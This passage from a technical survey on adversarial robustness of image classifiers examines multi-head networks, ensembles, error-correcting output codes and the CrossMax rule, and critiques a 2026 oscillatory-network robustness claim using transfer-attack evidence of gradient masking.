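Sharing a backbone can make it easier for an attack on one task to damage the others. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues compared networks that shared from zero to all five of the backbone's layers. They attacked one task at a time and divided the average damage to the other tasks by the damage to the attacked task.

| Task under attack | Spread with separate backbones | Spread with a fully shared backbone |
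|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| Surface normals | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Depth | 0.08 | 0.15 |

*Attacking all tasks at once using adversarial examples in multi-task learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, describes a fundamental trade-off in which sharing parameters can improve accuracy but helps attacks spread. The networks compared differ in size as well as in sharing, since the fully shared one has 21 million parameters and the three separate ones have 64 million in total. More sharing does not always increase the overall damage. On Taskonomy, both joint attacks did less average damage to the fully shared network than to the separate ones.

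The same spread occurs when a developer puts several heads on a frozen public encoder. Pulfer and colleagues trained a classification head and a segmentation head on a small DINOv2 network:

| Target of the attack | Classification (%) | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| Classification head | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| Segmentation head | 40.6 | 9.2 |
| Backbone's patch features, using neither head | 0.1 | 11.6 |

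Attacking the backbone directly damages performance on both tasks almost as much as attacking each head separately, so adding heads to such a backbone does not make the attacker's job harder.

Keeping a head secret may not protect it either. *Adversarial Attacks on Hidden Tasks in Multi-Task Learning* (Zhe, Nagaike and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who has the backbone and the heads for some tasks, but no head or labelled data for the hidden task under attack. The attacker fine-tunes a copy of the network on the visible tasks until it forgets the hidden one, then uses PGD-style optimisation to search for a perturbation that makes the original backbone produce the copy's features. On photographs of faces and clothes, the attack reduced performance on hidden tasks by at least 20% more than earlier attacks without access to the hidden task, and had only a limited effect on the visible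 tasks.

Separate backbones reduce the spread of an attack from one task to another but do not prevent it, and they help less if they have the same architecture. *Multi-Task Adversarial Attack* (2020) found that perturbations computed on one multitask network also greatly reduced the performance of another with a different design. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), Chen, Monteuuis and Petit tested separate networks for object detection and segmentation on driving scenes, with ε = 16/255. An attack on a detector with a ResNet-50 backbone reduced the score of a ResNet-50 segmentation network from 19.8 to 1.5, and that of a segmentation network with a transformer backbone from 21.0 to 9.4. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit suggest that using a different backbone for each task may be more robust than sharing one.

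They also detect attacks by comparing the objects that the two networks find. The detector raises an alarm if too few objects match in position and label. It separated clean from attacked images almost perfectly for the best pairs of networks. But each attack targeted only one network, so the test does not cover attacks that make both networks detect the same wrong object.

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *One Object, Multiple Lies*, show that an attack can cause consistent errors of this kind when the tasks share one network. They attacked Florence-2, a model that switches between image tasks according to written instructions. A single perturbation had to make the model mistake an object for a chosen alternative, such as a cat for a dog, in four tasks: captioning the image, detecting objects, naming the object in a region and locating a named object. With ε = 16/255, the attack succeeded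 on all four tasks at once for 47.1% of images.

The success rates on the four individual tasks were 76.5%, 56.5%, 84.9% and 64.9%. If successes on different tasks were independent, all four would occur together on about 24% of images. The actual rate is twice that, so a perturbation that fools one task is more likely to fool the others too. An attack designed only against the task of naming the object in a region still fooled all four tasks on 42.0% of images.

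## Giving one network several heads for the same label

When heads predict different things, an attacker can attack one output and ignore the rest. A developer can prevent this by training every head to predict the same label and combining their predictions. The attacker then has to change the combined prediction. This approach also needs no extra labels in the training data.

For nine averaged heads whose gradients have correlation ρ, the cancellation formula for multitask networks puts the strength of an attack on the average, relative to an attack on one head, at

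$$\sqrt{\frac{1+8\rho}{9}}.$$

With uncorrelated gradients this is one third, so the attacker needs three times the perturbation. At ρ = 0.8 it is 0.91, so the attacker needs only about 1.1 times the perturbation. Even the threefold gain is modest. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network in Gupta and colleagues' tests kept 18.6% accuracy at 1/255, so tripling the perturbation it can withstand would give it the same accuracy at 3/255, well short of the usual 8/255.

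Heads on a shared backbone tend to have highly correlated gradients. Let $J$ hold the derivatives of the backbone's features with respect to the pixels, and let $v_i$ be the gradient of head $i$'s loss with respect to the features. The gradient that the attacker uses is

$$g_i = J^\top v_i,$$

with the same $J$ for every head. Suppose there are two features, which depend on unrelated pixel patterns, and the first is ten times as sensitive to the pixels as the second. One head has $v_1 = (1, 1)$ and the other has $v_2 = (1, -1)$, so they use the features in completely different ways and the two vectors are at right angles. Multiplying by $J^\top$ gives $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ along the two patterns, and the cosine between these is 99/101, or 0.98. The backbone's most sensitive feature dominates both gradients. In practice the $v_i$ are probably similar to begin with, since the heads share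 a label.

Separate networks each have their own $J$, so their gradients can differ more. But networks trained on the same images often learn similar features, and an adversarial example for one frequently fools another.

### Rewarding networks for making different guesses

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses separate networks, usually three small ResNet-20s, and averages their probabilities. The networks are trained together with a term that rewards disagreement about the wrong classes. For each training image, the method removes the true class from each network's output, scales the remaining probabilities to a vector of length 1, and computes the squared volume that these vectors span. For two networks this is $1 - c^2$, where $c$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It is 0 if both networks divide probability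 among the wrong classes in the same proportions, and 1 if no wrong class gets probability from both.

A second term rewards uncertainty in the averaged prediction. Without it, each network would ideally give the true class a probability of 1, leaving no probability on the wrong classes to differ between networks. When both terms are used with three networks and ten classes, each network ideally spreads its leftover probability over three wrong classes that the other networks don't use. For a photograph of a dog, one network might give a little probability to car, frog and ship, and another to plane, truck and cat. Pang and colleagues expected this to stop a perturbation that fools one network from fooling the others.

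However, the penalty depends only on the networks' outputs for clean training images, not on their gradients or their outputs for nearby images. The networks can therefore disagree about a clean image of a dog and still all classify a slightly altered copy as a cat.

At ε = 0.01, or about 2.5/255, the method raised accuracy under PGD from 23.4% to 48.4% and slightly raised the ensemble's clean accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues were suspicious because at ε = 0.02 the ensemble's reported robustness was higher than that of an adversarially trained one. The original PGD attack took only ten steps of size ε/10, so no pixel value could move by more than ε in total. From a random starting point, about half the pixel values could not reach the opposite end of their allowed range.

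They made the attack stronger in stages, all at ε = 0.01:

| Attack on the three-network ensemble | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps of ε/10 | 48 |
| Steps three times as large | 26 |
| 50 steps | 20 |
| 250 steps | 10 |
| Three attempts per image | 7 |
| Brendel-Bethge attack added | 5 |
| Brendel-Bethge attack repeated | 0 |

The Brendel-Bethge attack starts from a misclassified image far from the original and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. Longer PGD had already removed most of the apparent robustness, and this attack removed the last few points.

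### Giving each output a different question

In *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, Verma and Swami make the outputs differ by assigning each class a codeword, such as a string of 16 bits, and training each output to predict one bit. One output might separate cats, ships and trucks from everything else, while another splits the ten classes differently. The model chooses the class whose codeword best matches the predicted bits.

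The idea comes from communication over noisy channels. In the usual encoding, with one output per class, the codewords of two classes differ in only two places. In the 16-bit code that Verma and Swami use for CIFAR-10, any two codewords differ in eight. If $d$ is the smallest number of differing bits, the nearest codeword is still the right one after as many as

$$\left\lfloor \frac{d-1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

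errors, which is three for $d = 8$. An attacker therefore has to flip at least four bits.

Verma and Swami argue that this forces the attacker to change the image more, as long as the outputs are no more sensitive to the pixels than an ordinary network's. In the earlier condition $m(x) > K\varepsilon$, the code increases the lead $m$ without changing $K$. But flipping four bits is no harder than flipping one if the same perturbation flips all four. Verma and Swami recognised that correlated errors weaken a code, so they divided the bits among four separate networks. With a 16-bit code, each network has four outputs on one backbone, and only those four share features.

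The best model reportedly kept 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, or about 8/255. The same evaluation showed nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image grey. Verma and Swami took the drop in accuracy as ε increased as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the results did show gradient masking and traced it to the code, which passed the outputs through a sigmoid, a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm before computing the attack's gradient.

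They removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm, and replaced the cross-entropy with a loss that directly compares the score of the correct class with the highest score among the wrong classes. Accuracy fell below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, from five random starting points each, and counted an attack as successful if it worked at any step. Accuracy fell below 5%.

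Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, tested how much sharing feature extractors matters. They trained 16-bit models in which each feature extractor served four, two or one of the bit classifiers. As a control, they trained 16 separate networks that each predict all ten classes. The last column gives accuracy under the most successful ℓ∞ attack on each model, at ε = 0.031.

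| Model | Clean (%) | Under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 ordinary networks | 90.9 | 0.0 |
| 16-bit code, four bits per extractor | 88.5 | 1.4 |
| 16-bit code, two bits per extractor | 87.5 | 7.1 |
| 16-bit code, fully separate networks | 85.8 | 26.4 |

Less sharing made the models harder to attack, but also larger. Size alone doesn't explain the result, because the 16 ordinary networks failed completely. When four bits shared an extractor, successful attacks most often left eight bits wrong, enough to turn one class's codeword into another's. With separate networks, the number of wrong bits was often closer to the minimum of four.

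The 26.4% may still be an overestimate. Philippon and Gagné used 200 steps of untargeted PGD, without the nine targets and repeated starts that Tramèr and colleagues needed to get from 20% to below 5%. Even if the figure is accurate, reaching it takes 16 networks trained for 1,000 epochs each, whereas one-step adversarial training of a single network reaches 43.21%.

Longer codes did not help. The most robust 64-bit model kept 23.6%, although its code can correct 15 errors instead of three. Philippon and Gagné suggest that with so many bits, some classifiers end up learning nearly the same split of the classes. *Contrastive ECOC* (2025), a more recent output-code defence, proposes learning the codes. A fair test of any such defence needs both an attack that bypasses the decoder's unstable operations and a control with the same amount of sharing.

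### Why ordinary attacks misjudge ensembles

*MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) shows that even AutoAttack can overestimate an ensemble's robustness. One reason is that most ensembles average their networks' probabilities. If a network gives the right class a probability of 99.99%, its softmax is saturated, so it contributes almost nothing to the gradient, even when changing its answer is the best way to fool the ensemble.

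The other reason is that diversity training makes the networks' gradients point in different directions, so their sum is a poor guide for the attacker. But the attacker may not need to fool most of the networks. Suppose two networks each give cat 60% and truck 35%, and a third gives cat 0.5% and truck 99%. The average is 40% for cat and 56% for truck, so fooling one network out of three changes the answer. In tests on ensembles of eight, some attacks succeeded after fooling only three networks when the ensemble averaged probabilities, and only two when it summed logits.

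MORA weights each network's gradient by how much the ensemble's lead would change if that network's lead changed. It gives no weight to networks that already misclassify the input, and it rescales the logits so that confident networks still have a usable gradient. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01, about a third of the usual budget, for ensembles that average probabilities. "Diversity penalty" is Pang and colleagues' method, and GAL penalises networks for having similar gradients. DVERGE trains each network on adversarial examples made from the others.

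| Ensemble | Clean | 500-step PGD | AutoAttack | MORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity penalty, 3 networks | 92.88 | 5.98 | 0.98 | 0.34 |
| Diversity penalty, 8 networks | 93.48 | 9.22 | 3.94 | 1.32 |
| GAL, 3 networks | 89.41 | 8.13 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| GAL, 8 networks | 92.45 | 53.39 | 37.46 | 27.44 |
| DVERGE, 3 networks | 91.99 | 44.49 | 30.58 | 25.26 |
| DVERGE, 8 networks | 91.65 | 59.13 | 56.71 | 55.57 |

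For GAL with eight networks, accuracy measured under PGD is nearly twice that under MORA, and the AutoAttack figure is ten points too high. The larger ensembles seem to resist very small perturbations, but at ε = 0.02 MORA reduced the accuracy of most of the ensemble defences in the study to 0% or close to it.

The rule for combining answers can also make an ensemble harder to attack with standard tools without making it more robust. Yu and colleagues combined the same three networks, trained with the diversity penalty, in three ways. AutoAttack left 6.13% accuracy with majority voting, 0.98% with averaged probabilities and 0.22% with summed logits. The MORA attack left 0.29%, 0.34% and 0.21%, respectively.

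### Heads on every layer and the CrossMax rule

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, put all the heads on one backbone. They build the classifier in four stages:

1. Shrink each 32 by 32 image to 16, 8 and 4 pixels across and keep the original too. Add noise, small shifts and slight changes of contrast and colour, scale all four versions to the same size, and stack them so that the network receives 12 colour channels instead of three.
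2. Fine-tune an ImageNet-trained ResNet-152 on these stacks, using the ordinary label loss and a small learning rate.
3. Freeze the backbone and train a linear classifier on the features of each layer.
4. Combine the layer classifiers with a rule called CrossMax.

The argument for using several layers is that they fail under different attacks. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked the final classifier of an ordinary ResNet-152, the heads on most earlier layers still gave the right answer. Attacks on early, middle and late layers mainly affected heads in the same part of the network. However, each of these attacks targeted a single layer, and a white-box attacker can target them all. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan averaged the layer heads, accuracy under attack fell to zero at a perturbation size of about 3/255, the same as for the final head alone. When they combined the heads with CrossMax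 instead, some accuracy remained at 5/255.

CrossMax is designed to prevent a few very confident heads from determining the output. It subtracts each head's highest score from all of that head's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the heads from all of that class's scores. The output for each class is its third-highest resulting score. In this invented example, an attacker has made head 5 extremely confident that a cat is a truck. Each cell lists the scores for cat, dog and truck.

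| Head | Original scores | After subtracting each head's highest | After subtracting each class's highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 2, 1 | 0, −2, −3 | 0, −1, −3 |
| 2 | 5, 2, 1 | 0, −3, −4 | 0, −2, −4 |
| 3 | 4, 3, 0 | 0, −1, −4 | 0, 0, −4 |
| 4 | 5, 1, 3 | 0, −4, −2 | 0, −3, −2 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 20 | −20, −20, 0 | −20, −19, 0 |
| **Combined** | 3.6, 1.6, 5.0 (mean) | | 0, −2, −3 (third-highest) |

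The mean picks truck because of head 5 alone, and CrossMax picks cat.

The example also shows how CrossMax can mislead a gradient attack. Suppose the attacker wants the network to answer "dog". The output for dog comes from head 2, so small changes to the dog scores of heads 1 and 4 have no effect. Head 3 is the closest to answering "dog", but raising its dog score from 3 to 3.5 lowers the output for dog from −2 to −2.5, because it raises the number that CrossMax subtracts from the whole column. An attacker who follows the gradient will therefore try to make head 3 less likely to answer "dog". On a shared backbone, a perturbation that raises the dog score of head 2 will often raise that of head 3 too, and the two effects on the output partly cancel.

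Fort and Lakshminarayanan also tried CrossMax on ten separate ResNet-18 networks, using the median of each column. At 4/255, the ensemble kept 22% accuracy with both subtractions in the right order. Leaving out either subtraction or reversing the order gave 0% or 4%. The two researchers considered accidental gradient masking very unlikely. But the networks were the same each time, so such a large change from the combining rule alone is a good reason to try a transfer attack. KellerJordan tried one in the public code repository *Evaluate-CrossMax-Ensemble*, and adversarial examples computed on the ordinary ensemble reduced the CrossMax ensemble's accuracy from about 77% to about 2%.

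For the full method on CIFAR-10, Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported these results under the version of AutoAttack for randomised models, at 8/255:

| Model | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-resolution backbone, final head only | 89.17 | 41.44 |
| With layer heads and CrossMax | 87.14 | 53.12 |
| Three such models combined | 90.20 | 71.88 |

The last figure is for three models rather than one network with several heads, and it comes from 128 test images, which gives a standard error of about 4 points. It would have put the method close to RobustBench's top score of 73.71%, without any adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, three combined models reached 48.16%, above the best published figure of 42.67%.

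Fort and Lakshminarayanan also started from a plain grey image and changed its pixels to maximise the network's score for a chosen class. The result often looked like that class to a person, whereas the same procedure on an ordinary network produces patterns that look like noise. Adversarially trained networks also tend to have gradients that make sense to people, so this suggested that the robustness was real.

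### What a stronger attack left

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the single-backbone version with the released code and attacked it again. The original attack passed 60% of the planted-example tests that Zimmermann and colleagues had designed, below the required 95%. Plots of the loss around an image had large spikes. Turning off the randomness smoothed the plots, and averaging over many random draws removed most of the spikes.

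The main change was to attack a copy of the model that averages the layer heads, then test the resulting images on the real model, which uses CrossMax. The table gives accuracy at 8/255 on 100 test images, averaged over ten runs.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| 500-step PGD on the full defence | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| PGD on the averaging copy, then transferred | 32.6 | 22.2 |
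| With EoT | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| With more steps, more random draws and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Separate attack based on APGD | 13.8 | 15.9 |
| Better of the last two attacks | 10.9 | 13.6 |

The transferred examples succeeded much more often than direct attacks, so CrossMax was masking the gradient. The final PGD attack used up to 400 steps and up to 100 random draws per step, five times as many as AutoAttack used.

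The 10.9% is imprecise because it comes from only 100 images, but the gap from 61.8% is too large to be chance. Zhang and colleagues did not report results for the same attacks on the multi-resolution backbone without the layer heads, so the remaining robustness may come from the noisy input stack rather than from having several heads.

These figures come from the second version of the paper because the attack in the first had a bug. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured its 8/255 limit from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the perturbation could reach $k \times 8/255$ after $k$ stages. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reported perturbations of up to 160/255. The first version therefore could not show that the defence fails within the 8/255 limit.

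Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error Fort had found and withdrew the affected results. For the corrected PGD attack, they saved the images to disk and checked them with a separate script. They also added results from an independent evaluation of the defence by Schlarmann, Croce and Hein, whose attack gives similar figures.

In the note, Fort writes that the defence keeps "non-trivial robustness" when attacks respect the limit. The corrected results are compatible with that, since ordinary networks score 0.0% on CIFAR-10 at this budget and 13.6% is well above chance on CIFAR-100, but not with the original claim of robustness close to that of the best adversarially trained networks. Fort also reports that correctly limited attacks often change images in ways that make sense to people. Zhang and colleagues saw this in only some of their adversarial examples, and concluded that readable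 gradients are not reliable evidence of robustness. ME-Net, an earlier defence, also had readable gradients but low robustness.

They still consider the multi-resolution idea useful for purposes that do not depend on worst-case robustness. It helps to visualise what a classifier has learned, to generate and edit images with a single CLIP model, and to make adversarial images that transfer to commercial models such as GPT-4.

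### Multi-head methods that use adversarial training

Several methods with two heads or multiple branches, including THAT, Dual Head Adversarial Training and BORT, reportedly produce robust networks. All three use adversarial training, so their results cannot show that extra heads can replace it.

Extra outputs do not always help adversarial training either. Yu and colleagues tested DVERGE ensembles with added adversarial training at ε = 0.03. Increasing the ensemble from three networks to eight raised clean accuracy from 83.78% to 86.69% but lowered accuracy under the MORA attack from 42.65% to 39.35%.

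Robustness also depends on how the adversarial training examples are made. When Philippon and Gagné trained their 16 separate bit classifiers with two-step PGD against the whole ensemble, accuracy under attack was 34.2%. It rose to 41.6% when they attacked each classifier individually during training, with almost the same clean accuracy. An attack on the whole ensemble can stop once it has flipped enough bits to change the label, so some classifiers train on images that are not adversarial for them.

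## Judging a 2026 claim: self-supervised pretraining on an oscillatory network

In September 2026, Habibi and colleagues reported that a network trained without adversarial examples keeps 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of up to 8/255. No adversarially trained network on RobustBench scores that high. Their method, Oscillatory Predictive Learning (OPL), combines an oscillatory backbone with self-supervised pretraining. The claim needs the same checks as the similar one for CrossMax, which lost most of its apparent robustness under a transfer attack.

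### A network of coupled oscillators

The backbone comes from *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons (AKOrN)* by Miyato, Löwe and colleagues. It builds on the 1975 Kuramoto model, which describes how interacting oscillators synchronize.

An ordinary neuron outputs a single number. An AKOrN neuron is a vector of length 1 in $N$ dimensions, and only its direction carries information. OPL uses $N = 2$, so each oscillator is like the hand of a clock. The 128 channels at each position of the feature map form 64 such oscillators. One update works like this:

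$$\Delta x_i = \Omega_i x_i + \operatorname{Proj}_{x_i}\Big(y_i + \sum_j J_{ij}\, x_j\Big), \qquad x_i \leftarrow \frac{x_i + \gamma\, \Delta x_i}{\|x_i + \gamma\, \Delta x_i\|}$$

The term $\Omega_i x_i$ turns oscillator $i$ at its own learned speed. The vector $y_i$ comes from the image and pulls the oscillator. The sum is the pull of nearby oscillators, with weights $J_{ij}$ from a learned convolution. The projection removes the part of the total pull that points along $x_i$ and keeps the part that turns the oscillator. The division then restores the oscillator's length to 1.

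Suppose two oscillators point at 0 and 60 degrees, the coupling is 0.2, the step size γ is 1 and nothing else acts on them. In one step, the coupling turns each oscillator towards the other by $0.2 \times \sin 60°$, or about 0.17 radians, which is about 10 degrees. The gap shrinks from 60 degrees to about 40.

After three updates, a readout step computes the lengths of weighted sums of the oscillators and passes the result to the next unit as its $y$. OPL has three such units, followed by an ordinary classification head. By default, the oscillators start in random directions, so the network's output for the same image can vary between runs.

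Habibi and colleagues argue that if a perturbation disturbs some of the oscillators, their neighbours can pull them back. That is plausible for local damage, but an ℓ∞ attacker can change every pixel and so can try to push whole neighbourhoods in the same wrong direction. The coupling would then reinforce the error.

### Predictive pretraining

The pretraining method is X-PhiNet, which Ishikawa, Yamada and colleagues (2024), in *PhiNets*, modelled loosely on the hippocampus. Yamada is also one of the four researchers behind OPL. Each training step has four parts:

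1. Make two altered views of an image and compute their features $z_1$ and $z_2$ with the backbone.
2. Use a small network $h$ to predict $z_2$ from $z_1$, and $z_1$ from $z_2$.
3. Use another small network $g$ to turn each prediction into a prediction of $z$, the features of the unaltered image. A slow copy of the backbone computes $z$.
4. Update the backbone, $h$ and $g$ to improve the predictions, then move the slow copy's weights 1% of the way towards the backbone's.

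For one image, the loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\cos(h(z_1), \bar z_2) + \cos(h(z_2), \bar z_1)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\|g(h(z_1)) - \bar z\|^2 + \|g(h(z_2)) - \bar z\|^2\big],$$

where a bar marks a target that the gradient treats as fixed. Anyone reproducing OPL should note that its listed settings give the squared-error part a weight of 0.5 and add an "orientation loss" with a weight of 0.1, which is missing from the published equations.

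Ishikawa and colleagues call their method robust in the sense that training is less likely to collapse into identical features for every image and is less sensitive to the weight-decay setting. They make no claim about robustness to adversarial attacks.

After 400 epochs of pretraining, Habibi and colleagues keep the slow copy, add a classification head and fine-tune the whole network on labels for another 400 epochs. Both stages use only the CIFAR-10 training images, and neither includes an attack.

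### What pretraining adds

They trained all four models needed to separate the effect of the backbone from that of the pretraining. They attacked the models with AutoAttack-rand, the version of AutoAttack for randomised models, using 20 random draws per step.

| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Clean (%) | AutoAttack-rand (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.17 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 with X-PhiNet pretraining | 82.04 | 0.17 |
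| AKOrN | 84.99 | 64.98 |
| AKOrN with X-PhiNet pretraining (OPL) | 86.81 | 76.63 |

Pretraining alone does not improve the ResNet-50's robustness, which agrees with the results for SimCLR and other encoders. This is the firmest finding in the table, because a stronger attack could only lower a score that is already close to zero. Most of the claimed robustness comes from the backbone. Pretraining appears to add 11.65 points on AKOrN, if the attack is equally effective with and without pretraining.

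Self-supervised pretraining does not reliably raise the score, even on this backbone. SimSiam, a simpler method with one predictor and no slow copy, reached 74.80% after 400 epochs, nearly as high as X-PhiNet. BYOL reached 58.57% after 200 epochs and 46.15% after 400, both below AKOrN with no pretraining. A version that AKOrN's developers pretrained with SimCLR on a different dataset reached 58.91%, though other settings may have differed too.

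The comparison also lacks a control for training time. X-PhiNet processes two views with gradients and one image without. By Bartoldson and colleagues' count, this takes 7 units of computation per image, compared with 3 for training on labels. If AKOrN alone trained for 400 epochs, OPL should take about 3.3 times as much computation. The published totals are $3.99 \times 10^{18}$ operations for OPL and $1.19 \times 10^{18}$ for AKOrN alone, a ratio of 3.4, so AKOrN alone probably trained for 400 epochs. A fair control would train it on labels for 800 epochs, or for about 1,340 to match OPL's computation.

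### A transfer attack does better than the direct one

Habibi and colleagues ran several other attacks. Their PGD attack used five random starts and averaged five draws per step. For the transfer attack, they used 100 steps of PGD to compute adversarial examples on a separate ResNet-50.

| Attack at 8/255 | AKOrN alone (%) | OPL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack-rand | 64.98 | 76.63 |
| PGD, 10 steps | – | 79.80 |
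| PGD, 20 steps | – | 77.90 |
| PGD, 50 steps | – | 76.51 |
| PGD, 100 steps | – | 76.10 |
| Square | – | 81.81 |
| Transfer from ResNet-50 | 67.05 | 70.59 |

A transfer attack, computed on a different network without access to OPL's weights, lowers OPL's accuracy six points further than AutoAttack-rand does. Transfer is also stronger under the ℓ2 norm at a budget of 0.5, where it reduces accuracy to 78.52%, compared with 82.11% for direct PGD. A black-box attack that is stronger than a white-box one is a standard warning sign of gradient masking, and at the least it shows that the white-box attack missed many adversarial examples.

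Habibi and colleagues acknowledge this. They do not treat the AutoAttack-rand result as a worst case and write that "stronger adaptive attacks may further reduce robust accuracy", though the abstract still leads with 76.63%.

The transfer results also lower the estimate of what pretraining adds. On AKOrN without pretraining, the direct attack is slightly stronger than the transfer attack, as is normal. Pretraining raises accuracy by 11.65 points under the direct attack but by only 3.54 under transfer, and it also raises clean accuracy by 1.82 points. Much of the apparent gain may therefore come from pretraining making the network harder to attack with gradients rather than harder to fool. If each model is scored under the attack that is most successful against it, the gain is 5.6 points, but this figure is still uncertain because both scores are only upper bounds on robust accuracy.

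Habibi and colleagues defend their result by noting that the Square attack, which uses no gradients, does less damage than the white-box attacks. They call the opposite order "a canonical signature of gradient masking", but their own transfer attack does more damage than the white-box attacks. Square may also have been too weak here, because the OPL evaluation doesn't mention the averaging over runs that Croce and Hein use for randomised models.

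They also argue that accuracy keeps falling as PGD takes more steps, which they take as a sign that the gradients are informative. The gradients clearly help the attack find adversarial examples. But, as with Pang and colleagues' ensemble, we can't tell from a falling curve how much more a better attack would reduce accuracy.

### Bounds on the two attacks together

A full score would combine the two attacks image by image. The published averages don't allow this, but they do limit the answer.

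OPL classifies 86.81% of clean images correctly. AutoAttack-rand overturns 10.18 points of these and the transfer attack 16.22. If the transfer attack succeeds on every image that AutoAttack-rand breaks, the combined accuracy is simply 70.59%. If the two attacks break entirely different images, it is

$$86.81 - 10.18 - 16.22 = 60.41\%.$$

The combined accuracy is therefore between about 60.4% and 70.6%, assuming that images misclassified when clean stay misclassified under attack. If the two attacks succeeded independently of each other, it would be 62.3%. Images close to a decision boundary are probably vulnerable to both attacks, which would make the true figure somewhat higher.

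These limits are approximate. The 76.63% is a mean over five independently trained networks, with a standard deviation of 0.76 points, but the paper gives no spread for the clean and transfer figures, which may describe a single network. Replacing the mean with the 100-step PGD result of 76.10%, which the paper reports next to the same clean accuracy, moves the lower limit to 59.9%. The network's randomness adds a little more uncertainty, since it can classify the same attacked image correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next.

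Even the upper limit of 70.59% changes OPL's ranking, placing it below Bartoldson and colleagues' network (73.71%) and the result Wu and colleagues report (74.97%). It is also below DiffPure (71.29%), a diffusion-based purifier that Habibi and colleagues list as the best earlier randomised defence, although DiffPure did not face this transfer attack. On CIFAR-100, Habibi and colleagues report 50.44% under AutoAttack-rand and no transfer result. CrossMax also appeared to set a record on CIFAR-100 before stronger attacks on a single model removed most of its robustness.

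### Where the gradients might go wrong

Both attacks in AutoAttack-rand are untargeted versions of APGD. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) describes AutoAttack's untargeted versions as fast but less effective than the targeted ones. AutoAttack can also greatly overestimate the robustness of randomised models. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, 2025) describes a randomised ensemble that kept 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the full AutoAttack but only 18.2% under an adaptive attack at the same budget of 8/255.

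Oscillations can interfere with gradients. *Adversarial Defense via Neural Oscillation inspired Gradient Masking* (2022) attributes the robustness of one kind of oscillating neuron to gradients so steep that they vanish or explode, which weakens the attack. Those neurons communicate through discrete spikes and differ greatly from AKOrN's, so the result only justifies checking whether AKOrN has the same problem.

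When AKOrN's developers trained a version without the projection in its update rule, clean accuracy rose from 84.6% to 89.9% and robust accuracy fell from 64.9% to 0.1%. The projection limits each turn to a quarter circle, but it can also make an oscillator overshoot. Suppose an oscillator points at 0 degrees and a pull of length 50 points at 10 degrees. With γ = 1 and no rotation of its own, the oscillator swings to 83 degrees. The next update sends it back to about −5 degrees, and it keeps swinging. Without the projection, it would move almost exactly to 10 degrees and stay there.

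In this state, the oscillator's sensitivity to the direction of the pull depends heavily on the angle between them. If the oscillator points along the pull, shifting the pull by one degree turns the oscillator by 41 degrees, but the same shift has almost no effect when the two are at right angles. A gradient computed at one image could therefore be a poor guide to nearby images. Nobody seems to have checked whether trained networks receive pulls this strong, but the AKOrN paper reports noisy fluctuations when $N = 2$.

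Such fluctuations could also produce some real robustness, much as training on noisy images does. The developers also trained ResNets with heavy Gaussian noise. Their accuracy was 22.3% and 25.5% under AutoAttack, and 85.2% and 83.9% on clean images, respectively. A noise-trained ResNet is a better baseline for OPL than one trained without noise, because it has similar clean accuracy and, like OPL, is trained without adversarial examples.

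### Weak baselines and a narrow setting

The ResNet-50 in the comparison reaches only 82% on clean images, while a well-tuned standard network reaches about 95%. According to the published settings, all four models used the same optimiser and learning rate, which may not suit a ResNet. This hardly affects the robustness result, since better-trained ResNets also score about zero, but it does affect the comparison of clean accuracy. OPL scores 4.6 points above this baseline and 8.0 points below RobustBench's standard WideResNet, which reaches 94.78%. The 8.0-point loss is close to the average Bunzel found for adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, so OPL does not avoid the usual drop in clean accuracy.

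The number of dimensions per oscillator has a much larger effect. The table shows some of the settings that Habibi and colleagues tried, each with 400 epochs of fine-tuning.

| Dimensions ($N$) | Updates per unit | Pretraining epochs | Clean (%) | AutoAttack-rand (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 400 | 86.81 | 76.63 |
| 2 | 3 | 200 | 84.68 | 69.56 |
| 2 | 5 | 400 | 65.36 | 54.05 |
| 4 | 3 | 400 | 92.06 | 0.03 |
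| 4 | 5 | 400 | 92.10 | 0.02 |

Going from two-dimensional to four-dimensional oscillators raises clean accuracy by five points and removes all the robustness. AKOrN's developers had seen the same collapse, to 0.00%, in a network that mixes convolution and attention. Habibi and colleagues conjecture that two-dimensional oscillators are bound so tightly to each other that an attack cannot shift single features, whereas four-dimensional oscillators have enough freedom to shift with the perturbation. The result fits gradient masking equally well, because the gradients work in the four-dimensional network and the attack succeeds completely.

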